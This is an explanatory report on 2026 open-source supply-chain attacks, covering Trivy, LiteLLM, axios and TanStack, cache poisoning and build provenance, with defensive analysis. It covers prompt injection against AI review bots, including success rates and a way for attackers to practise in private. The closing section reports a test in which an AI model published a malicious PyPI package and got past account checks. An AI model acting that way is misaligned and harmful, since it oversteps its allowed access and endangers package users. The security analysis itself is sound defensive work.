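Anthropic publishes test results for its models in documents called system cards. Hamsen and colleagues took from them the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in a series of injection attempts. In 100 attempts, the chance was 21.7 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 40.7 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.5. For the small model Haiku 4.5, it was 58.4 per cent in only 10 attempts. Anthropic has since released newer models, but these figures show how quickly small risks add up over repeated attempts.

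If the 100 attempts on Opus 4.6 were independent, each would have about a one in 410 chance of success. An attacker who opened one issue in each of 1,000 projects with equally resistant bots could then expect between two and three successes. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.783¹⁰, or about 91 per cent. Opening the issues would cost the attacker almost nothing. If each review cost $0.39, as ambient-code's did, the projects would together pay about $390 for their bots to read the issues.

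In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the code-changing attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 6.3 per cent of cases in the first round. Four more rounds more than tripled the success rate, to 20.8 per cent. Five independent rounds at the initial rate would have given 28 per cent, but repeated attempts on a single target are not really independent. The rate was presumably lower because some flaws were hard to get past the reviewer however often the attacker tried.

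Maintainers may not see an attacker's failed attempts. The issue-diagnosis assistant in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* was open to the public and gave detailed replies even when an injection failed, so an attacker could practise in a personal repository and use an injection on the real target only once it worked. Khan's tests on a copy of Cline's repository show that an attacker can do the same with a project's own triage bot, because the bot's workflow is public.

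### What AI review catches

Projects without AI review also take a risk, because the alternative is often a hurried look by one maintainer or no review at all. In Gong and colleagues' main experiment, Sonnet 5 withheld approval from about four-fifths of the vulnerable pull requests through all five rounds, even though the attacker was reading its explanations. At ambient-code, the AI reviewer clearly explained to the maintainers an attack that a tired person might have missed in a long file of instructions.

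Datadog's detector, BewAIre, flagged both of hackerbot-claw's malicious pull requests to datadog-iac-scanner. It collects the changed lines from each pull request or push, adds context, and passes them through two stages of language models, which classify the change as benign or malicious and give reasons. A malicious verdict goes to Datadog's security monitoring system, where staff decide whether to treat it as an incident. The first alert came too late to prevent the attack, but it led staff to the vulnerable workflow.

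Fooling a detector of this kind gets one malicious change past one check, whereas an attacker who fooled Cline's bot could run commands. Hamsen and colleagues recommend designing AI workflows on the assumption that an injection will eventually succeed, and give an example workflow that sorts pull requests into three categories. It saves the pull request's untrusted title in a file. Claude then runs in a step without the project's GitHub token, where it can read only that file and write only to one other. The next step accepts Claude's answer only if it is one of the three category names, and a final step uses the token to apply the label. With these limits, a successful injection could put the wrong label on a pull request but could not install a package or reach a publishing token.

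## Trivy, LiteLLM and axios: incident response left incomplete and obstructed

On 1 March 2026 Aqua Security disclosed the first breach of Trivy, its vulnerability scanner, and began replacing the project's credentials, but some of the attacker's access survived. On 19 March someone used it to make Trivy steal secrets from its users' build servers. By the end of the month attackers had also published malicious versions of two popular libraries, LiteLLM and axios. In all three cases the attackers also tried to suppress the warnings.

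### Why replacing credentials one at a time failed

Aqua Security missed some credentials and did not revoke the others all at once, according to the project's security advisory on GitHub, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). The rotation took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets as Aqua created them.

Suppose an attacker has stolen the date library's npm token and a GitHub token that can change its workflows. On Monday the maintainers replace the npm token and store the new one in the project's GitHub secrets. The attacker then uses the stolen GitHub token to add a workflow that sends out those secrets, including the new npm token. On Tuesday the maintainers replace the GitHub token, but the attacker can still publish the package with the new npm token.

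Hirschberg therefore advises projects to revoke the old credentials before issuing new ones, and to accept the downtime. To do this, maintainers need a complete list of what the attacker could have reached. They also have to stop the workflows, check that the old credentials no longer work, and create the new ones from an account and a computer the attacker never controlled. If the malware might delete files when a token stops working, as some Shai-Hulud variants do, they have to isolate the infected machines before revoking any tokens.

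The downtime would have been considerable for Aqua because so many of its workflows depended on aqua-bot's token. The project instead kept working and published a normal release, version 0.69.3, on 3 March.

Hirschberg and Stéphane Robert (stephane-robert.info, 2026) both call an incomplete rotation worse than none. This seems too strong, because the attacker can no longer use the credentials that were revoked. But the announcement gave users 18 days of false assurance. Robert also complains that Aqua has not explained how many credentials it missed, or why.

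### Seventy-six moved tags

Many companies run Trivy through `trivy-action`, a workflow component that more than 10,000 workflows on GitHub refer to. Most workflows name such components by version tag, so an attacker who moves the tag can change what those workflows run without editing the workflow files.

On 19 March the attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags in `trivy-action` and all seven in `setup-trivy`, a related component. Every moved tag in `trivy-action` pointed to a copy of the latest code with one file replaced. The new file searched the build server's memory for secrets, sent them to a web address that misspelled Aqua's name, and then ran the usual scan, so users saw the output they expected.

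The attacker also gave each forged commit the author, date and message of the original, so the list of changes in the project's history looked familiar. A closer look would have shown that the copies lacked the GitHub signature the originals carried, and that commits supposedly from 2021 were built on code from March 2026. According to Proulx, GitHub's public record of events does not show when someone moves a tag this way, so companies that monitor that record could not detect the change.

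The remaining tag, 0.35.0, was the newest. Aqua suggests at one point that the attacker left it alone because it already pointed to the code used as the base for the forgeries. Elsewhere it credits GitHub's immutable releases setting, which locks a release and its tag. The project had turned this on for `trivy-action` on 4 March, but it did not protect releases published earlier. The second explanation is more convincing, because an attacker can normally move a tag to a new commit built on the old one. After the attack, GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious versions, possibly because the attacker had published new locked releases from the moved tags. Aqua then could not reuse the old tag names, so it had to publish clean copies under new ones.

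An attacker had used the same method a year earlier, in March 2025, moving all the version tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a component used by more than 23,000 repositories, to a commit that printed build secrets in public logs. Hirschberg traces that attack to a token stolen from another project, SpotBugs. CISA issued an alert, and security companies advised projects to pin components to a commit hash, but most workflows that used `trivy-action` evidently still relied on tags.

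Pinning actions to a commit hash protected most, but not all, of the projects that used it from the Trivy attack. Until April 2025, `trivy-action` fetched `setup-trivy` by tag, so a workflow that pinned an older commit of `trivy-action` could still load malicious code indirectly. Pinning also does not verify who wrote the code. Sharma's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (2026) describes how the update bot Renovate detected that the tag had moved and proposed the malicious commit's hash as a routine update to the networking project k8gb, whose workflow ran it.

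### A release that the project's own automation sent out

The attacker also used a pinned hash as a disguise. At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, they tagged a commit in Trivy's repository as version 0.69.4. The commit carried a real maintainer's name and seemed to pin `actions/checkout` to a hash, as security guides recommend. But the hash belonged to a forged commit, probably pushed from a fork. GitHub serves commits from forks under the original repository's name, although it shows a warning on the commit's page.

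The new tag started Trivy's release workflow. The forged component downloaded malicious source files, the workflow compiled them into the program, and a setting the attacker had added skipped the final validation. The workflow then published the result on GitHub, on three services for container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) and as Linux packages. The workflow already had the passwords for these services, so the attacker did not need them.

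Homebrew, a package installer for macOS and Linux, also picked up the release automatically. Its bot proposed the new version at 18:05, the tests passed on six platforms, and the update was merged at 19:35 without human review. Proulx at first reported that Homebrew had distributed the backdoor. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* corrected this a few days later. Homebrew compiles Trivy from the public source, which never contained the malicious files.

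### How long containment took

Aqua says the attack was contained at about 20:38 UTC, roughly three hours after it began. That is fairly accurate for the malicious release, but the times in the advisory show that other parts of the attack lasted longer.

| Malicious component | Available from (UTC) | Until (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, 21:42 | About 3 hours |
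| `setup-trivy` | 19 March, 17:43 | 19 March, 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| `trivy-action` | 19 March, 17:43 | 20 March, 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| Container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, 01:40 | About 10 hours |

The start times for the two components mark the earliest suspicious activity in Aqua's logs, so the tags may have been moved later. Sharma estimates that they were moved at about 18:45, and ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) gives 22:08.

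The attacker still had access after 20:38. Between 21:31 and 21:37, according to ramimac.me, someone used aqua-bot to add workflows to three of Aqua's repositories, including `trivy-action`, to extract more secrets. Three days later the attacker used a stolen password to publish two malicious container images on Docker Hub, a public store for such images, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua concluded that the attacker had regained access.

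The maintainers later reset all the project's credentials and apologised. In a closing statement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) wrote that the project had failed to protect its supply chain adequately or respond as effectively as it should have.

### The Trivy discussion disappears

On the evening of 19 March, users were warning each other about version 0.69.4 in the GitHub discussion where Aqua had disclosed the first breach. Someone then used aqua-bot to delete the discussion. At 22:13 UTC a user opened a new one to ask where it had gone. Just before midnight, another user confirmed there that the release was malicious and reposted technical details saved from the deleted discussion, including the web address that received the stolen data.

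Twelve minutes later, accounts began flooding the thread with generic praise such as "this solved my issue". ramimac.me counted 96 accounts within about 30 seconds, Proulx counted 47 in 12 seconds, and Sharma counted at least 17 in a single second, so these counts probably cover parts of the same burst. The comments pushed the technical details out of sight and could have made the thread look like a solved support question. Two-thirds of the accounts in Proulx's count were more than two years old and had believable histories, so a filter for new accounts would have missed them.

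### LiteLLM

Any secret that a build server held while running the malicious scanner may have reached TeamPCP, the group that later published the Mini Shai-Hulud code. Within a day, according to Hirschberg, the group had used stolen npm tokens to infect 47 packages with a worm named CanisterWorm. On 24 March the group reached LiteLLM, a Python library for using AI models from many companies. People and build servers install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

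LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) both attribute the theft of LiteLLM's credentials to Trivy, which LiteLLM used in its build checks, but the exact route is unproven. Boost Security found only the clean version of Trivy in a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March, and LiteLLM did not use `trivy-action`. A developer or another build job may have downloaded the compromised release directly. The build job that installed Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets, including the password for publishing on PyPI.

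The attacker uploaded two malicious versions straight to PyPI. The second, 1.82.8, contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, even in programs that don't use LiteLLM. The malware itself started Python, so each copy unintentionally launched another.

An engineer's laptop at the software company FutureSearch installed LiteLLM version 1.82.8 six minutes after it appeared. The laptop was soon running 11,000 processes, and the engineer forced it to shut down. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's subsequent investigation with Claude Code. Claude first concluded that the processes were "not malware" and blamed a runaway session of its own. The engineer kept asking, and Claude found the malicious file about half an hour into the investigation. As with xz, people discovered the attack partly because the attacker had made a mistake.

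| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The first malicious version appears on PyPI |
| 10:52 | Version 1.82.8 appears |
| 11:48 | A user reports it on LiteLLM's GitHub page |
| 11:58 | The FutureSearch engineer emails PyPI |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning on its own website |
| 12:49 | The attacker closes the GitHub report |
| 12:58–13:01 | The attacker makes 70 private repositories public |
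| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |

The last time is calculated from PyPI's account. PyPI says it received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later, about two and a half hours in total. LiteLLM reported only about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is better because PyPI controls the downloads. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. An earlier count by FutureSearch, which assumed a 46-minute window, found 46,996.

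PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations at the time were fetching the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's official container image listed exact versions and was not affected.

### A report closed by a maintainer's account

The attacker used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the GitHub report without comment, and the malicious package stayed on PyPI for about another 22 minutes. FutureSearch's warning had sent readers to that report for updates, and they would have found it closed and full of thank-you comments. Boost Security later counted 334 comments, 293 of them spam from 123 accounts that rotated through eight phrases.

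Most of these accounts belonged to real developers, and some dated from 2009 and 2010. Boost Security thinks the attackers stole login sessions from infected computers and posted without the owners' knowledge. It compared the 123 accounts with 95 spam accounts from the beginning of the Trivy flood and found 89 in both groups. This is good evidence that one operator controlled both floods, or that two operators shared a supply of stolen accounts.

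Closing the report probably did not delay the quarantine, because PyPI had already known about the malware for 51 minutes. The closure may have misled people trying to find out whether they were infected, though nobody has measured how many.

### How the axios maintainer was deceived

axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web, and about 174,000 npm packages depend on it. Its lead maintainer described the attack in a post-mortem that Solar Designer (2026) quoted on Openwall's security mailing list.

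About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted the maintainer and invited them to a Slack workspace. It had the company's branding, channels with links to the company's posts, and profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. The impostor then arranged a Microsoft Teams video meeting in which several people seemed to take part. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. Assuming it was part of Teams, they installed the "update", which gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

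The attacker published a malicious version of axios from the maintainer's npm account at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and another at about 01:00. Both versions added a dependency that installed a remote-control program on the user's machine. The account had two-factor login, but this did not help once the attacker controlled the maintainer's computer. Datadog's *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) points out, as a visible clue, that the previous release had used trusted publishing and the malicious one had not. The project had set up trusted publishing for its current series of versions, but npm still allowed the account to publish without it.

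The attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account. A StepSecurity researcher reported the compromise on the project's page at 02:19 and again at 02:32, and the attacker deleted both reports. A third report, posted at 03:00, stayed up. The post-mortem dates the first deleted reports to about 01:00, so there may have been earlier ones.

A second maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, had noticed the problem by 01:38 but had fewer rights than the stolen account, so they could not remove it from the project and the attacker could undo any fix. DigitalBrainJS told users about the deletions and contacted npm. npm removed the malicious versions after they had been available for roughly three hours, at 03:15 according to the post-mortem or about 03:40 according to Datadog. The lead maintainer first responded publicly at 04:08.

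Datadog thinks a different group attacked axios, because the methods did not match those used against Trivy and LiteLLM.

### Scripts, people and suspected AI

The attackers used scripts for the fast steps. At LiteLLM, the attacker changed the descriptions of 15 repositories in three seconds, then made 70 others public in alphabetical order, in batches about two seconds apart. The floods were also too fast and repetitive for people to have typed them. An ordinary script with a stolen token can do all of this.

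The axios deception took two weeks of work by people, or by something very good at imitating them. The maintainer wrote that the attackers had "cloned" the founder's likeness, which may mean AI-generated video or a copied photograph and profile. The maintainer also compared the method to a campaign in a Google report on social engineering with AI, but the resemblance does not establish which tools the attackers used on axios.

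Hirschberg reports an assessment that an AI tool wrote CanisterWorm. The worm itself spread by fixed rules, like the Shai-Hulud worms, and none of the investigators found an AI agent making decisions in the March attacks. The clearest use of AI was by defenders at FutureSearch, where it misread the evidence at first and then helped an engineer without security training publish a warning 72 minutes after the first symptom.

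### Getting warnings past the attacker

The warnings that worked mostly appeared in places the attackers did not control. StepSecurity published its findings about Trivy on its own website. On 20 March, the Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) cited them as the basis for restricting which workflow components the foundation's projects could use. When the malicious container images appeared two days later, a contributor to Openwall's mailing list warned that the attack was still under way. Homebrew's maintainers went back to the previous version of Trivy without waiting for its repository to be safe.

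Warnings on outside channels are hard for readers to verify. In *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on the Python community's forum, a user asked for help confirming the news because they had looked for version 1.82.8 and found only the older 1.82.6. PyPI may already have removed the bad version by then. On GitHub, a new account claiming to belong to the locked-out LiteLLM maintainer posted a photograph of a person holding a handwritten, dated sign. Boost Security could not tell whether the account belonged to the maintainer or to the attacker, mocking the response.

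A project can reduce this confusion by naming a second channel before an incident, such as a mailing list or a page on its own website. The channel should use different accounts and passwords from the code repository, or an attacker may take over both. Giving a second maintainer equal rights would also have helped at axios, since DigitalBrainJS could then have removed the stolen account. However, this also gives attackers another powerful account to steal.

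Registries are the most useful place to send a report, because they can stop the downloads and a project's maintainers cannot delete reports sent there. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM through its reporting form. It also gives extra weight to reports from a group of trusted researchers, and enough of these reports can trigger a quarantine without action by PyPI's staff. Such reports triggered the quarantine of telnyx, another package that attackers compromised in the same campaign. That quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, though, 45 minutes slower than for LiteLLM.

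## TanStack: malicious releases with valid build provenance

Reviewers read source code, but users run the program built from it. An attacker who controls the build can add code to the program that reviewers won't find in the source.

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained how to do this with a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. He altered a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He also made it recognise its own source code and add both alterations whenever it compiled that code. He could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source, and every compiler built with the infected one would still have them. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use code or tools made by someone they do not trust.

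In 2020 investigators discovered an attack on the build process at SolarWinds, whose software many companies and US government agencies used to monitor their networks. According to the SLSA specification, the attacker compromised the build platform and installed a program that added malicious code during each build. SolarWinds then signed the infected updates and sent them to customers as usual. The signature correctly showed that the files came from SolarWinds, but customers had no way to check what had happened during the build.

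### What an attestation contains

npm introduced provenance attestations in 2023 so that users could trace a package back to its source. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares them to the record of a painting's past owners. Besides the repository, workflow and build server, an attestation records the commit, the event that started the workflow and a fingerprint of the package file.

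The project does not need its own signing key. Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* describes how GitHub's attestations work, and npm's use the same signing service, Sigstore. The running workflow requests an identity token from GitHub that identifies the workflow and its repository. It then sends the token to Sigstore, which checks it and returns a certificate that contains the same details and expires after ten minutes. The build signs the attestation with the certificate's key.

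Trusted publishing relies on the same kind of identity token, so any code that obtains these tokens during a release run can publish a package with a valid attestation.

The registry adds an attestation of its own, confirming that an authorised user published the package, according to npm's *Generating provenance statements*.

To check a GitHub attestation, a user runs a tool that computes the downloaded file's fingerprint, fetches the matching attestation, and verifies its signature and certificate. The tool then compares the repository named in the certificate with the one the user expected. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* warns that attestations provide no security benefit unless someone verifies them.

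### The SLSA build levels

The table summarises how SLSA's *Build* defines the levels of its standard.

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces provenance, which may be unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Prevents tampering after the build |
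| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps | Prevents tampering during the build |

SLSA's *Producing artifacts* sets out the isolation rules for level 3. The platform must make it impossible for:

- a build to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance
- builds that run at the same time to influence each other
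- a build to affect the environment of a later build
- a build to put false entries into a cache that another build uses

The platform must also not open any service that lets outsiders influence a build, unless the provenance records what they did. These rules apply even between builds of the same project. SLSA also requires a build to produce identical output whether or not it uses a cache.

### From a pull request to the release workflow

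On 11 May 2026, the day of the attack, TanStack's Tanner Linsley published a detailed account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The table gives the times of the main events in that account.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 17:16 | The attacker copies TanStack's router project and names the copy "configuration", so that searches for forks will miss it |
| 11 May, 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request |
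| 11:11 | The attacker adds the malicious code, and a privileged workflow runs it |
| 11:29 | The workflow saves a poisoned cache entry |
| 11:31 | The attacker removes all changes from the pull request and closes it |
| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated fix, which starts the release workflow |
| 19:20:39 | The first malicious versions reach npm |
| 19:26:14 | A second set reaches npm |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |

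The privileged workflow, `bundle-size.yml`, fetched and built each outsider's version of the code. GitHub's approval rule for first-time contributors did not block it, because the rule does not cover the `pull_request_target` trigger that the workflow used. The rule did hold back TanStack's ordinary test workflow, which used a safer trigger.

As a precaution, `bundle-size.yml` ran the build in a separate job with read-only permissions. But those permissions apply only to the job's normal GitHub token. GitHub's caching component saves files with a different, internal token, so the job could still write to the cache. That cache was shared with the main branch, because a privileged pull-request workflow runs as part of the main project.

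The cache held packages downloaded by pnpm, the installer TanStack uses. A workflow finds its cache entry by a name calculated from the project's lockfile. TanStack's lockfile is public, so the attacker could work out the name the release workflow would look for and save malicious files under it. Khan described this technique, called cache poisoning, in 2024. It was also the likely route into Cline's nightly builds.

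The post-mortem leaves open whether the setup step in `bundle-size.yml` called the caching component, which still had to be confirmed from the logs. But a 1.1-gigabyte cache entry with the right name appeared 18 minutes after the malicious code arrived, so cache poisoning is a well-supported explanation.

The attacker then only had to wait for the release workflow to run. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an ordinary bug fix, which started the workflow and loaded the poisoned packages. Another merge about a minute later started a second run that also loaded them. Neither merge added malicious code to TanStack's source, so a review of the source would have found none, as in Thompson's example.

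### Stealing the workflow's identity

TanStack had adopted trusted publishing, so the workflow had no stored npm token for the attacker to steal. All of its maintainers used two-factor login, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. But the release workflow had permission to request an identity token, and the attacker's code was now running inside that workflow.

The post-mortem gives two accounts of how the code got the identity token it used to publish directly to npm. According to its analysis of the causes, the code found the token by searching the memory of the program that runs GitHub's jobs, but according to its timeline, the code requested a token through the workflow's permission. Both methods were possible because the build ran where it could reach the publishing identity. The attacker copied the memory-reading script from the March 2025 tj-actions attack, including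 a comment crediting its source.

npm received two malicious versions of each of 42 packages, 84 in total, in just under six minutes. One of the packages, react-router, normally has over 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch.

Each version contained a large script that was not in the public source. It also listed an optional dependency, which was a commit in the attacker's fork that GitHub served under TanStack's address. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) explains that this dependency started the malware and then failed on purpose, so that npm would discard it and leave no trace among the installed packages. The malware was the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which went on to infect packages from other publishers. Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring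 software, was among the companies affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment.

Once the cache was poisoned, prepared code carried out the rest of the attack without further decisions by anyone. Whoever opened the pull request replaced its contents several times between 11:01 and 11:11, which looks like trial and error by a person or an AI agent. The malicious commit listed its author as "claude", but the post-mortem found that the attacker had made up this identity, so the name is not evidence that an AI system took part.

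### Detection and response

TanStack had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. The post-mortem's summary puts detection within 20 minutes, but its timeline puts it at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious versions were published and 24 minutes after the second set. Snyk reports that automated analysis flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication. Such a warning protects users only if it reaches the registry or their installers in time.

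Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) claims that the company's scanning tool mapped the same route even earlier, on 16 April, and that the company alerted clients who used the affected packages. This is a vendor's account, published after the attack. In its post-mortem, TanStack mentions no such warning and admits that its team had never audited its privileged workflows, although the danger was well known.

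The maintainers acknowledged the report at about 20:00 and ten minutes later removed other team members' right to push code, in case the attacker had also compromised their computers. By 21:00 they had checked all 295 TanStack packages and begun marking the malicious versions as deprecated, which warns users but does not stop downloads. By 21:30 they had found the faulty workflow, emptied the caches of all their repositories and merged a fix.

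TanStack's maintainers could not delete most of the malicious versions themselves because other packages depended on them, a problem Postman had also faced six months earlier. Linsley emailed npm's security team at about 20:30, and npm removed the files later that evening, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*.

Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack later turned off its caches, pinned the components in its workflows to commit hashes and replaced the `pull_request_target` trigger with `workflow_run`. The new trigger is not safe in itself, because it can also run with the project's own permissions after an outsider's pull request. GitHub later restricted how workflows fetch outsiders' code under both triggers.

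The team also considered accepting pull requests by invitation only. Masiero reports that TanStack conceded this would not have stopped the attack, which is puzzling, since the attack began with an outsider's pull request. The stronger objection is that the restriction would discourage newcomers, whose path to becoming maintainers often starts with a pull request.

### Did level 3 provenance fail?

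Several reports said the malicious packages had valid SLSA level 3 provenance. Snyk called this the first documented npm worm to produce such provenance. If those reports were right, SLSA's highest build level would have given users false assurance about 84 malicious files.

The SLSA project disputes the level, saying that npm's provenance reaches only level 2, which does not require isolation between builds. Level 3 requires that a build cannot poison another build's cache, influence a later build or reach the signing identity, and the attacker did all three. The project agrees that the signatures were valid and adds that the attestations were accurate, because TanStack's release workflow had produced the packages.

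SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the lower grade predates the attack. While GitHub's attestations were still in beta, the blog Engineer in Tokyo explained that they reach only level 2 by default because the project's build steps run on the same machine as the signing key. GitHub's documentation gives the same default level. Both sources describe GitHub's attestations, but npm's rely on the same arrangement.

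SLSA is also right that level 3 would have blocked the cache step, but this is true by definition, because a platform that allows cache poisoning does not meet level 3. It is less clear whether TanStack could easily have moved to a platform that meets level 3.

GitHub recommends reaching level 3 with a reusable workflow, a shared set of build instructions that runs on a separate virtual machine. GitHub calls this separation the critical difference between levels 2 and 3. It protects the signing key from the project's other build steps. But if the reusable workflow loaded packages from the project's shared cache, it could still load poisoned ones. A project might therefore have followed GitHub's advice, described its packages as level 3, and still been open to the cache attack.

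GitHub closed this gap in June. According to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), workflows that outsiders can start can still load files from the main branch's cache but can no longer save to it. Under this rule, the malicious code in the TanStack attack would still have run, but it would not have reached the release workflow. The rule should also cover triage bots like Cline's. GitHub says a later setting, `cache-mode`, lets maintainers limit cache access for individual workflows and jobs.

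The safer version of `actions/checkout`, released the same month, blocks the kind of request that `bundle-size.yml` made. But TanStack's workflow specified version 6.0.2 rather than the movable `v6` tag, so it would not have received the fix automatically. Maintainers can also switch the protection off, and it does not cover workflows triggered by comments.

### What level 3 would still miss

SLSA's specification limits level 3 to ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". If a maintainer merges malicious code, a level 3 platform will build it as written and issue an accurate attestation. Jia Tan could not have obtained level 3 provenance for the altered xz archives because they were prepared by hand. Jia Tan could have obtained it by putting the altered script in the repository and letting a build server package it.

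According to SLSA, a package's level also does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. Suppose the date library's build downloads an infected tool from npm in the normal way. The tool can change the library during the build without breaking any isolation rule, because the build requested it. Postman's build server installed the Shai-Hulud worm this way.

SLSA also doesn't cover the privileged pull-request workflow at the start of the attack. Even on a level 3 platform, the attacker could have run code in that workflow and stolen any secrets it held.

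Snyk recommends that projects restrict trusted publishing to one workflow and one branch instead of trusting the whole repository. This stops an attacker from publishing through a different workflow, but it would not have helped here. According to the post-mortem, the attacker published as `release.yml` on the main branch, the same workflow and branch that Snyk's example allows.

Snyk also reports that the worm forged attestations for the packages it infected later, citing code that generates a key pair and signs statements with it. Ordinary Sigstore signing also begins by generating a key pair, so this code alone does not establish forgery. A proper check would reject the signature unless Sigstore had certified the key, which it does only for a signer with a valid identity, such as a workflow's.

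If TanStack's builds were reproducible, an independent rebuild of the kind SLSA suggests could have exposed the attack, because the poisoned cache could not have reached the rebuilder's machine. Users could also download the rebuilder's copy instead of TanStack's. But comparing the two builds would not reveal Thompson's attack if both parties used the same infected compiler, because both builds would contain the same backdoor.

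### Two failed runs

Two workflow runs published the malicious packages, and GitHub marked both as failed. The attacker's code broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step. The packages still appeared on npm, with attestations linking them to the runs that had skipped that step.

The first run ended at 19:20:47, eight seconds after its packages reached npm. An automatic check could have raised an alarm then, more than five minutes before the second set of packages appeared and about half an hour before the outside report. But SLSA notes that the standard provenance verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded.

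SLSA estimates that such an alert could have shortened users' exposure by hours, which seems too optimistic if only TanStack had received it. The maintainers would have gained about half an hour but still had to wait for npm to delete most of the files. Users' exposure would have been shorter if npm itself had checked the runs and blocked the packages automatically. This check would cause some false alarms, because a legitimate workflow can publish a package and then fail at a later step, such as posting the release notes.

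The broken tests were also a piece of luck, as the post-mortem acknowledges. A more careful attacker could have left them working, and both runs might then have ended normally.

Another defence is to require a person's approval before a release becomes public. npm added this option, called staged publishing, in May 2026. GitHub explains that a workflow can upload a package, but users cannot install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. With this option turned on, the stolen identity alone would not have been enough to publish the malicious releases. The maintainer would still have had to notice something wrong, and a request to approve new versions on 11 May might have looked routine because someone had just merged two fixes.

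### The missing attestation at axios

Unlike the malicious TanStack releases, the malicious axios releases of March 2026 had no provenance attestations. npm generates attestations automatically for packages released through trusted publishing, which the attacker did not use. The previous axios release did use it, so that release should have had an attestation.

npm did not require an attestation, so people's computers installed the malicious versions anyway. Google, which attributes the attack to a North Korean group, supported affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

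An installer could refuse any new version that lacks an attestation when the previous version had one. Users would sometimes have to make an exception for a legitimate release that a maintainer published by hand. The rule would probably have blocked the malicious axios releases, but it would have accepted all 84 malicious TanStack versions.

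## A malicious PyPI package that reached a malware scanner

npm accepted the malicious axios and TanStack releases because a registry checks who is publishing a package, not what the package does. Registries rely on moderation to find malware, and most of that work happens after publication. In July 2026 an AI model published a malicious package on PyPI and used it to break into a security company that scans packages for malware.

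### How registries moderate

Moderation starts when someone opens an account. PyPI requires an email address, refuses addresses from some throwaway email providers, and tries to keep bots off its registration page. These checks make mass sign-ups harder but don't reveal what a new user intends to do.

The registry and security companies scan new packages for malware after they are uploaded. A scanner can search the code for suspicious patterns, or install the package on a test machine and record what happens. Searching the code is quicker and safer. But many malicious packages contain only a small program that downloads the rest of the malware when it runs, and a scanner has to run the package to examine that part.

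People also report malicious packages. Before reporting LiteLLM, FutureSearch engineer Callum McMahon had Claude inspect a fresh copy in an isolated container to confirm that PyPI was still offering the malicious file. Willison (2026) notes in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* that Claude also suggested the address to write to.

If the evidence looks convincing, PyPI can quarantine the package, which stops people from installing it while staff decide whether to delete it. Quarantine is reversible, so a mistaken quarantine does less damage than a mistaken deletion.

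### How Mythos 5 published its package

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' real systems during security tests. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test. The model also ran without the filters that block misuse in Anthropic's public products.

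Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Anyone who registered that name could decide what the staff installed, so the model set out to publish malware under it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says this may have been the intended solution, though presumably on a simulated registry.

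Opening a PyPI account took most of the session. The model had a plan by action 69 of 1,881 (an action is one step, such as a command) but didn't publish the package until about action 1,400. Email providers required a phone number, and the model couldn't find a free one. It tried to pay for one with payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, but neither worked. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

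PyPI's account checks delayed the model for about 1,300 actions, until it got past them with an email service missing from PyPI's blocklist. Many people would have given up by then, but an agent can keep trying for hours at little cost to whoever runs it.

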